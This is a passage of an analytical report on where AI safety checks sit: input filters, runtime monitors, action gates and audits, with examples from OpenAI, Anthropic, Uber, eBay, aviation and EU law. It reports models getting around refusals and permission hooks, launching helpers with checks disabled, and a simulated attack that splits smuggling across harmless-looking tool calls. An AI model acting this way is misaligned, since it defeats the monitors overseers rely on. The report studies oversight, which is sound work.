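Dantas and colleagues sorted 38 studies of agent safety by when checking happens. They put 15 before execution, 8 at run time and 6 after the task, so checking after the task is by this count the least common of the three. They classed the other 9 as having no defined time.

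But these categories don't match the question very well. Five of the 15 "before execution" studies describe tools that translate English into formulas, which other software would then have to enforce. Many of the other ten cover checks on a plan or program that a model has already written, so the checks happen after the model's reasoning but before any action. Four of the six studies in the "after" group are benchmarks that score agents in tests. These can show that an agent is unsafe, but they don't monitor it in deployment.

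The review's search terms also shaped its results. Dantas and colleagues searched for phrases such as "model checking" and "temporal logic", and excluded studies of chatbots that don't plan. When they repeated the search in September 2026 to test their screening, it returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also returned 11 studies that the review had not included but all three reviewers judged eligible. With so few studies in each category, adding 11 could change the proportions considerably.

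A larger survey, *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), suggests that researchers pay little attention to what happens to agents over time. Of the 262 papers it mapped on validating agents, the largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid as its memory, software and surroundings change. The survey sorted papers by subject, so it doesn't show where anyone places checks.

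None of these surveys measures deployment. Researchers publish new methods, while a company may rely on a list of banned words that nobody would write a paper about. The surveys also count each method once, whether it has only been tested in a laboratory or screens millions of conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are one of the 45 methods in the jailbreak survey.

### What OpenAI runs

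OpenAI gives an unusually detailed first-hand account in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The card describes checks at several points:

| Check | What it covers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, then a reasoning model | Messages in all conversations | Blocks a high-risk response |
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal activity in higher-risk uses | Pause the text while another check decides |
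| Auto-review | Certain commands from the coding agent Codex | Before the command runs |
| Misalignment monitor | Agents' reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs | Alongside the agent's work |
| Account review | Accounts that reach a risk threshold | After the activity that raised concern |

The first check is a cascade in which the topic classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the reasoning model evaluates only those. The cascade is both an input check and an output check because it processes prompts and responses, though the final decision concerns the response.

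The misalignment monitor is the newest addition for outside customers. It checks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting data the user didn't ask them to delete. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company applies it to all of Astra's tool-using work in external deployment, at "significant compute cost". Internally, OpenAI uses a similar system on all tool-using Astra traffic, including training runs. That system alerts people who can stop the work.

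The agent doesn't wait for this monitor's result before acting. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur first. In the hospital example, the monitor might pause the dosing assistant just after it placed the order for 1,500 mg, and someone would still have to cancel the order. The monitor therefore gives weaker protection than an action gate, though it can act much sooner than a weekly audit.

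The monitor's ability to intervene also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests reach OpenAI without a lasting identifier that links them to earlier ones. The monitor still checks these requests and can send the customer an alert, but it can't reconstruct the whole task or pause the conversation automatically. One older interface doesn't have the monitor because it doesn't allow Astra to reason and use tools at the same time. A count of monitored requests wouldn't distinguish those where the monitor can pause the conversation automatically from those where it can only send an alert.

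Auto-review is an action gate in which a second model judges certain commands before Codex can run them outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. If the second model refuses a command, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested what models do after a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by submitting a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a deliberately poor configuration. GPT-6 Astra didn't try to get around the refusal in any run, though the test covered only one kind of restriction.

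OpenAI calls alignment, the training that shapes how the model behaves, the "primary lever" against harmful actions by the model itself, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. If "dominant" means the measure a company relies on most, this is evidence against calling monitoring dominant, at least for that kind of harm.

### What Anthropic and Google run

Anthropic's public services also place safety checks at several points. Its classifiers on the Fable models cover everything the model reads and can stop an answer partway through. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, adds a check on actions before they run, and Anthropic has reviewed flagged coding sessions afterwards.

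When the Fable checks block a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. The remaining sessions included some harmless requests, and the figure doesn't show whether the checks acted on the question or the answer.

Anthropic's internal monitoring has caught a model avoiding other checks. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (programs that approve or refuse an action), and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Such behaviour was detected in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

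Companies with equally good checks during a conversation can still differ greatly in what they can investigate later, depending on what data they keep. Customers have to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When OpenAI introduced the misalignment monitor, it kept its existing promises to some customers not to retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

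Google has put probes that look for misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini, following the research on production probes mentioned earlier. The probes are a parallel monitor, but their use doesn't show how much of Gemini's protection comes from them rather than other checks.

### Finished drafts in a payments system

eBay's engineers have described a system that once relied on checking finished drafts. When a buyer disputes a card payment, the other side can contest the claim with evidence such as delivery records and a short written summary. A language model drafts the summary. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, explain how the older process worked:

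1. The model wrote one complete draft.
2. A separate service looked for personal information.
3. Another service looked for forbidden content.
4. If a draft failed, staff dealt with it or the software asked the model to try again.

These checks were post-hoc in that they ran after the model had finished writing. They still ran before the document left the system, so they could keep a customer's address from reaching anyone outside.

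Sundar and Morabia call separate checks like these a common pattern but don't count how many companies use it. They found that each extra service added delay and that different teams wrote slightly different versions of the same rule.

Their replacement begins with an input check. Software extracts the text from any images and can remove personal details before the model sees the evidence. The model then writes several drafts at once, and the software gives each one a compliance score:

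C = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is the draft's result on check j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight of that check. The software releases the best draft if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it keeps trying until time runs out. It is designed to send low-scoring or high-risk cases to a person. In a typical run, the system makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

A draft can fail a serious check and still get a high average score. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that leaks an address but passes the other nine scores 90%, so software with a 90% threshold would release it. Engineers could prevent this by giving the privacy check a much larger weight, or by blocking any draft that fails it, whatever the total score.

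The reported business results look better than they probably are. The defence won 45.7% of 659 disputes with the new summaries and 34.6% of 1,548 in a comparison group, a difference of 11 percentage points. But eBay didn't assign disputes to the groups at random, as Sundar and Morabia point out, and the two groups contained different kinds of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | New system | Comparison group |
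|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50.5% won, of 501 | 48.7% won, of 708 |
| Item not received | 30.3% won, of 152 | 22.7% won, of 840 |

Fraud disputes, which the defence wins more often, made up about three-quarters of the first group and less than half of the comparison group. If the comparison group had the same mix as the first, its win rate would have been about 43%, leaving a difference of roughly 3 points. Win rates also don't measure safety, because a summary could help win a dispute and still expose private information.

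The company also had people review the generated evidence. Sundar and Morabia estimate an average rating of 3.17 out of 5 across 770 reviews, based on the 318 with labels. About three-quarters of the reviews had written comments, but only a tenth used the form's standard labels for problems. A dashboard that counted only those labels would have missed most of what the reviewers noticed.

The new system added an input check and kept the output checks, but moved them into the process that chooses a draft.

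### Power grids

Before acting, power engineers already use a trusted program to calculate flows and voltages, then compare the results with the network's limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language-model agents follow the same routine. The model would interpret the request and choose the tools, a solver would calculate the numbers, and the operator would see them only if they passed a verification gate.

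Not all published agents have such a gate. Rojas and colleagues compared three designs and rated the gate as implicit in X-GridAgent, partial in Grid-Agent and explicit in their own. They wrote the criterion themselves, so it isn't surprising that their design meets it best. Their wider review of agents for grid planning and operation found that papers were often unclear about the boundaries between the model's reasoning, the trusted calculation and the verification.

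*Grid-Agent* (2025) includes a check before any change could reach a real network. One language-model agent plans how to correct a problem such as an overloaded line, and another turns the plan into commands for a simulated copy of the grid. A validator then runs a new analysis to check whether the plan solved the problem without causing others. This is an output check on a proposed plan, although it uses a simulation.

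A gate doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a solution. In one of the case studies by Rojas and colleagues, an agent tried to repair 39 simulated situations in which part of a network had failed. It repaired 17 and reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%. When a result fails verification, their system retries a limited number of times and then reports failure instead of making up a number.

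These systems are research prototypes, and Rojas and colleagues write that agents' skills have barely reached engineering work that requires verified calculations. None of these studies reports an agent in service on a real grid, so their designs show where researchers would put a check but not which choice is most common among agents that control real grids.

### Vehicles and aircraft

The established practice in driving and aviation is to set limits in advance and watch for departures from them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. The standard emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when the system has left them and switching to safe behaviour. Finding a fault in a log after a collision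 may improve the next version of the software, but it can't protect the people who were in the car.

The collision-avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot is a deployed example of output monitoring, although it was supervising a person, not an AI controller.

Language-model agents lag behind that practice. Al-Refai and colleagues found that agent designs for power systems, vehicles and robots, computing centres and communication networks made limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring. They hope that agents will eventually have graded certification like that in aviation and car engineering, where the evidence an engineer must supply depends on how much damage a failure could do.

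Output monitoring after the fact is probably not the main safety method for vehicle control, although a standard doesn't show how many vehicles use a given method, and companies may satisfy it in different ways. Investigators examine recorded data after an accident, but operators don't rely on that to keep the vehicle safe during the journey.

### Medicine

Medicine has the strongest legal support for checking after a product is in use. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence about a device once it is on sale, which is known as post-market surveillance. Mirto and colleagues distinguish this binding duty from the guidance on how it applies to AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on planning changes to AI-enabled devices in advance, but its guidance on managing these devices throughout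 their life was still a non-binding draft in the version Mirto and colleagues cite.

These rules mainly concern a product's safety record. A manufacturer could comply by studying complaints and outcomes across thousands of patients, without reading each answer before a doctor sees it, so the duty is closer to a retrospective audit than to an output check. The rules also apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many general chatbots that people ask about their health.

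The Utah prescription service described earlier is a rare clinical deployment with a documented order of checks. Its physicians first review renewals before they are issued, then switch to reviewing them afterwards. Both reviews come after the AI's reasoning, but only the first can stop a renewal from being issued.

The Shanghai hospital's software is another documented clinical system, but it contains no language model. A hospital could run the same kind of check on a language model's output, as in the dorvane example, but the Shanghai results don't show how many hospitals have done so.

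Mirto and colleagues also work through a medical case to illustrate how an agent could fail. They invented the defects and thresholds in it, so the case is not evidence of what hospitals do.

### What the evidence supports for each meaning of "after"

Four of the AI services above have enough public documentation to compare. A dash means that the public documentation doesn't describe such a check, though the company may still have one.

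| Service | On inputs | While the model works | Before release or action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Topic screening | Misalignment monitor, activation classifiers | Reasoning model, Auto-review | Account review |
| Anthropic, Claude | Classifiers on what the model reads | Classifiers that can stop an answer | Action gate in Claude Code | Review of flagged sessions |
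| eBay, payment disputes | Removal of personal details | – | Scoring of drafts | Ratings of generated evidence |
| Utah service, prescription renewals | – | – | Physicians, first 250 requests | Physicians, next 1,000 |

All four services have a check before release or action and look at some results afterwards. Three also check inputs. But the table includes only services whose operators or observers have described their checks, so it can't be used to estimate how common these checks are across the industry.

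If "after" means after the model has reasoned but before anyone receives the answer, the evidence shows that output checks are common, but not that they are more common than input checks. The two largest AI services in the table use both, and published defences against jailbreaks check inputs more often than outputs.

The evidence is narrower for actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have gates in their coding agents, but each gate covers only some actions. OpenAI's Auto-review judges certain commands outside the sandbox, while Claude Code's gate skips edits that developers can review later and actions that only read files. Counting products that have gates would therefore miss the many actions that never pass through one.

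All four services also audit results after they take effect, though nobody has published what share of results these audits cover. If keeping a log counts as a check, this could be the most common kind, because ordinary software keeps logs too. But logging won't catch a harmful dose if nobody reads the log, so a survey of how common audits are would have to measure how many records people or software examine, and how soon.

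Some of the evidence is withheld deliberately. OpenAI describes its public account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of an internal report, and it leaves out details that could help attackers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* draws on two research papers to explain the filters on Fable 5. Public descriptions can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and by June 11 the changelog noted that an earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

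Even less is known about companies that rent a model and build their own service around it. Many use frameworks of ready-made parts for agents, such as LangChain or CrewAI. Al-Refai and colleagues rate these frameworks high for transparency but only medium for safety, because they mostly offer logs, tests, sandboxes and human approval without formal guarantees. A framework's features show which checks a company could turn on, but only the company knows which ones it runs, on what share of its traffic, and how often they stop anything.

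## Why developers choose output monitoring

The clearest safety reason for checking outputs is that a check has more evidence when it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Other reasons, such as quick installation and keeping a log, can explain why a company adopts output monitoring, but they don't make anyone safer, since they would apply equally to a filter that approved every dorvane order.

Developers' accounts of their own systems show why particular teams made their choices, but only a survey or interviews across many companies could show how common each motive is. One of the more detailed accounts is Uber's *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026), which describes the checks on the company's customer-facing agents. The guardrail reads each user's request before an agent starts work and each final answer before the user sees it. Because Uber checks both inputs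 and outputs, most of its reasons explain why it put a check outside the model, rather than why a developer would choose to check outputs over inputs.

### Access to the model

A company that rents a model over the internet can't read the model's internal activity or retrain it, so the company has to check the text and tool calls going in and out.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for military planning staff. Armed forces buy models as finished components and vendors update them on their own schedule, so a buyer can't rely on retraining. The buyer's engineers control the interface between an agent and the systems it acts on, and the researchers put their monitor there. They tested it only in simulation, so the paper documents the motive for a research design, not for a system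 in service.

Companies that build on commercial models may monitor outputs because they lack access to the models' internal activity, but this is an inference. It is consistent with what OpenAI and Google do, since both have full access to their own models and run checks on internal activity. However, OpenAI also checks outputs, so lack of access can't be the only reason for doing so. Lack of access also doesn't explain why a company would check outputs rather than inputs, because a company that rents a model can read both.

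A company with limited access may only be able to check at the interface, but such checks can be weak. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. It requests the protective medical marking for a flight, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft. The manifest's cargo field looks normal, but its free-text notes mention ammunition. Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they would send ammunition across the line under a marking that protects only medical flights.

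A monitor can stop the crossing only if it keeps a record of the marking, tracks the aircraft's location and reads the notes. In the simulations, a monitor that combined evidence on location, timing and text stopped every attack and raised no false alarms. Monitors that used only one or two of these types of evidence let a substantial share of attacks through. After a refusal, the agent still reached a permitted outcome about four times in five. A buyer can build such a monitor without access to the model, but it takes far more work than a filter that checks one output at a time.

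### Recognising a bad answer

People who design checks can often recognize a dangerous output without being able to describe every good one, and language models still make mistakes when they translate requirements into formal rules. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that nobody can list in advance all the hazards a household robot will meet. For example, a filter that prevents collisions can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. They propose adding checks that judge each plan in context, such as a second language model.

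Uber's results complicate this argument. Pal and colleagues tested their guardrail on messages to and from four imagined agents, one each for office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were harmless but outside the agent's job, such as a request for the travel agent to make a bank transfer. The researchers varied what they told the guardrail about each agent.

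| What the guardrail received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of forbidden things | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| A list of permitted things, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The guardrail worked much better with a list of permitted purposes than with a list of forbidden things. The forbidden list covered attacks, and a request for a bank transfer isn't an attack, so the guardrail usually let it through. But the test favoured the permitted list, because the researchers used it to decide which messages counted as out of scope and revised it after studying the guardrail's mistakes.

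Such a list may also be fairly easy to write. At Uber, a language model reads an agent's code, tools and product requirements, then drafts a list of the kinds of request the agent should handle. The guardrail then monitors live traffic without blocking anything, which reveals legitimate uses that the draft left out. The entries are written as descriptions in ordinary language, so nobody has to define every acceptable sentence.

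An output check also needs a specification. A person or program needs the 1,200 mg limit to recognise 1,500 mg of dorvane as an overdose. In aviation, Fenn and colleagues say that defining a "safe output" is the hard part of monitoring a neural network's outputs, especially if the monitor has no access to the inputs.

Ease of recognition is therefore a safety reason for output monitoring only where the check actually recognises the harm. This reason is strongest for errors that can be exposed by a calculation or a trusted record, and much weaker for errors that are hard to spot in a fluent answer.

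### Changing a check without retraining the model

Uber's account is direct evidence that modularity, the ability to change one part without rebuilding the rest, influenced a real design. The company runs many agents whose tools and purposes keep changing. Pal and colleagues considered training a classifier on examples from each agent, but it did worse on agents it hadn't seen and needed retraining whenever an agent's purpose changed. They also considered comparing each message with stored examples, which was very fast but required maintaining a collection for every agent.

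They chose a single language model as the guardrail, with a different set of rules for each agent. Agent teams edit their own lists, and a central list of attack patterns applies to every agent. A new set of rules first runs on a sample of live traffic without affecting users. If it passes, it takes effect on a limited share of traffic before the full release, and staff can restore the old rules. None of this requires retraining the guardrail or the agents.

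Replacing an output monitor quickly improves safety when someone discovers a new attack, because the company can respond before the next version of the main model is ready. But a company can replace an input check just as easily, and Uber uses the same model to check both inputs and outputs.

Kim and colleagues also argue for a separate check on safety grounds. They want it to have its own training and, as far as possible, its own data, so that it doesn't repeat the main model's mistakes and engineers can test it independently. They concede that this is hard when the check is a large model, because of the overlap in training data described earlier.

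Separate checks can also interfere with each other. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A check with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot stops while still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would have this check first find out whether the motion controller can keep a wider distance from the child, such as 1 metre instead of 0.3. If it can, the robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan somewhere farther away. This result is better, but the two checks have to exchange information, so engineers can't change one without considering the other. They argue for this design by example and don't test it.

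### Certifying a small monitor

Aviation developers have a different reason to check a neural network from outside. It may be impossible to certify the network itself. Civil aviation assigns functions a development assurance level from A to E. Developers of a level A function, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet the most demanding requirements for how they build and verify it. Fenn and colleagues report that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine how often a neural network will fail, or to show that its development was rigorous enough.

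Testing alone is not enough. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that conventional verification would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 11,000 years to log one hundred billion hours.

The alternative is to certify something simpler. Rowanhill and colleagues work this out for MIL-HDBK-516C, the United States military's airworthiness criteria. Without a monitor, the case for an aircraft's safety has the form

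C ∧ V ∴ P

Here C stands for what engineers must verify about the controller, V for what they must verify about the vehicle, and P for a safety property, such as staying inside a permitted area. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∴ means "therefore", although the conclusion rests on evidence and isn't a strict proof. If C covers everything a neural network might do, nobody can verify it in practice. With a filter between the network and the aircraft, the form becomes

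C′ ∧ R ∧ V′ ∴ P

R is what engineers must verify about the filter. C′ and V′ are smaller sets of requirements for the controller and the vehicle. C′ might include little more than the format and timing of the network's commands.

The filter in this case adjusts unsafe commands as little as possible, using the control barrier functions described earlier. For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, the argument runs as follows:

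1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter sends on only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.
3. Whenever the drone is in a safe state, at least one available command will keep it in a safe state at the next step.
4. The filter can find such a command in time.
5. The drone starts in a safe state, so it stays in one for as long as the filter is in control.

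The third step depends most on knowledge of the physical world. Engineers need a correct model of how the drone moves, and they need to know how strong disturbances such as wind can be and how long the delays in its sensors and motors are. If there are several constraints, they also have to show that one command can satisfy them all at once. For example, a drone that must stay below one altitude and above another needs enough room between the two. The evidence includes mathematical derivations, expert reviews and simulations of extreme cases.

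Rowanhill and colleagues identified two criteria in the relevant parts of the standard that a neural network could hardly meet directly. One requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions, and they found no limitation in using the filter argument for it. The other requires developers to show that software doesn't contribute to hazards. The argument meets that criterion only for hazards that the filter's constraints cover. For example, a filter that keeps a drone inside a boundary doesn't show that the drone will avoid other aircraft there. The researchers applied the argument to an abstract design, not to an approved aircraft.

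Fenn and colleagues examine the assumptions behind the same kind of argument in civil aviation. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes develop the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function only to level C. To do this with a neural network, they would have to meet three conditions:

- The network itself reaches at least level C.
- The monitor correctly detects every way the network can fail, under all operating conditions.
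- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

Engineers can probably meet the third condition by keeping the two systems apart, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two. With a monitor, engineers therefore need less evidence about the network, but they still need some. They can also claim the reduction only once in a design, so if they have already relied on another aircraft-level safeguard to justify level C, they can't use the monitor to justify a further reduction.

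Small design choices can also undermine the argument. If the network's own software cleans up the camera images before they reach the monitor, an error in that software could cause the monitor to give a wrong result, so the software would also need level A. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning, which brings back the original certification problem. Using a monitor also saves money only if it is much cheaper to build and certify than the network, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that engineers can assume this.

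This argument gives a reason to prefer monitoring outputs. A monitor that reads only inputs has to predict when the network will fail, which requires knowing a lot about how the network behaves. An output monitor needs only a test for whether the output is safe. Engineers could thoroughly verify the arithmetic that checks the dorvane order, but checking the sentence written for the doctor would probably require another language model, which is no easier to certify than the assistant. Certification is therefore a strong safety reason to use small, exact checks, but not to use the language-model judges that many agent developers choose.

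### Cost and delay

Both of Uber's checks can block a message, so neither can run in the background. Pal and colleagues set the time limit as a fixed fraction of the application's own response time. This gave a target of nine out of ten checks finishing in under 100 milliseconds.

In tests of the guardrail model on a single processor, with 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was between 57 and 61. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and 104 at the heaviest. At 50 requests a second, one check every two seconds is that slow on average. These times exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application. In an earlier comparison, the same model had a median of 95 milliseconds, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.

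The guardrail is fast partly because it writes a single token, for "allow" or "block". About 93% of each prompt consists of instructions and rules that don't change, so the software can reuse its earlier computation for that part. The guardrail also rejects prompts above a maximum length, 2.1% of production traffic, before the model reads them. If those rejections stop users' requests, the length limit may block more legitimate messages than the model's mistakes do, since Uber puts the model's false-alarm rate below 1%.

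The time limit clearly affected Uber's choices. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet it over the internet, so the company ran an open model on its own servers. It then had to choose between two models of similar size:

| | Model that Uber chose | Slower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay in the comparison | 95 ms | 150 ms |
| Attacks let through | 15% | 7% |
| Out-of-scope requests let through | 5% | 1% |
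| Legitimate requests approved | 99–100% | 96–99% |

The slower model let through about half as many attacks but blocked slightly more legitimate requests. Uber rejected it because it missed the time limit. The need for speed led Uber to choose a guardrail that was easier to deploy but weaker against attacks.

Waiting for the model to finish its answer may add more delay than running the output check itself. Suppose a model takes 10 milliseconds per token to write a 300-token answer, and a check takes 60 milliseconds. A service that streams the text can show the first words almost at once. If an output check needs the whole answer, the user sees nothing for the 3 seconds the model takes to write it, plus 60 milliseconds for the check. An input check of the same speed delays the first words by only 60 milliseconds.

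Delay is therefore a reason to check inputs, monitor a stream or audit answers after release rather than hold back a complete answer. It can also lead developers to check agents later in a task, and it is the documented reason AgentDoG 1.5 checks an agent only once, just before the final reply. Uber's guardrail doesn't inspect intermediate actions either, although Pal and colleagues plan to add this.

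Output checks take little engineering work to add, because a developer can place a filter after a model without changing the model or its tools. Running the filter on every answer can still be expensive, particularly if the filter is a language model. Action gates can also bring the verifier tax described earlier.

### Logging and monitoring duties

A record of outputs can help a company show a regulator or a court what its system did. One might therefore expect the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law of its kind, to favour output monitoring. Its main relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some products already covered by their own safety laws.

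The logging rule is less specific about outputs than the argument suggests. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The article lists in detail what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification: the times of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

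That list includes inputs but doesn't mention outputs separately. Compliance advisers fill in the details. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guide, for example, recommends recording both input and output data. An output log is a natural way to comply, but the law requires enough information to trace what happened.

According to *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and assess whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider needs a written plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A company could meet this duty by studying samples, complaints and failures. The article does not require it to check each answer before release, so the duty supports retrospective audits more than output checks.

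The European Union postponed many of the high-risk rules in a regulation signed on 8 July 2026. The main dates are now:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 12, for listed uses such as biometric identification | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12, for AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | The Act's general start date, 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

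Article 72 has not been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then. Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the Act's rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

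One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, when that timeline was last updated, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Guidance on the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents was also late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records a consultation on a draft in September 2025 but no final version.

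Makers of medical devices already have such a duty, and Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's summary, notes that EU rules extend it to diagnostic tests. In 2025, the group that coordinates those rules issued guidance, MDCG 2025-10, on how manufacturers should meet this duty. Article 72 of the AI Act lets them build the monitoring it requires into their existing system if the protection is equivalent. A manufacturer that already studies complaints and injuries could easily add a review of AI outputs.

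These laws may have led companies to choose output monitoring, but this is an inference, and AI companies were already checking outputs before the EU's high-risk rules took effect. Responsibility for decisions is, however, a motive in the military design by Kekatos and colleagues. An officer who accepts or overrides an agent's recommendation becomes responsible for it, so the system gives the rule and evidence behind each refusal.

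Outputs alone would often be a poor record for assigning responsibility. Al-Refai and colleagues list what else investigators need, including the agent's tool use, changes to its memory, the version of the rules in force and any human overrides. If the dosing assistant's order harms a patient, the order won't show whether the cause was the model, an altered guideline page or a pharmacist who dismissed an alert.

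Privacy concerns can lead companies to keep less data. OpenAI, for example, promises not to retain some customers' data. Uber's routine monitoring stores identifiers and totals instead of conversation text, and the company limits access to the samples it keeps and deletes them after a set period. These practices protect users but leave less material for later investigations.

### Turning outputs into a measurement

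A company can sample its system's answers, have people label them and calculate an error rate, which managers can compare from month to month. This is harder to do with a model's internal activity because few people can interpret it.

The block rate, the easiest number to collect, can be misleading. The gate in the earlier dorvane example stopped 65 of 1,000 orders, and 16 of those would have caused harm. Another gate might have the same 6.5% block rate but catch only 5 of the harmful orders. Pal and colleagues therefore don't treat block rates as error rates. They also don't count a disagreement between an old set of rules and a new one as an error until someone has established which was right.

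To test Uber's guardrail, a stronger model first labels a sample of messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree. They also examine a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both models might have missed the same attack. Uber reports that the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop.

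Uber requires a new set of rules to reach fixed thresholds on these measurements for three collections of messages: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. The team tests a change on different examples from those that prompted it, so that a rule can't pass just by fitting cases its author has seen. Finding and correcting errors this way improves safety. But Uber measures its input check by the same method, so ease of measurement doesn't explain a preference for outputs. It may still lead other companies to choose output monitoring, though this is an inference.

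Sampling works best for common errors. If one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. Reviewing flagged answers finds more of the harmful ones, but not those the check missed. A company could therefore report a low and stable error rate while knowing very little about the rarest and most serious failures.
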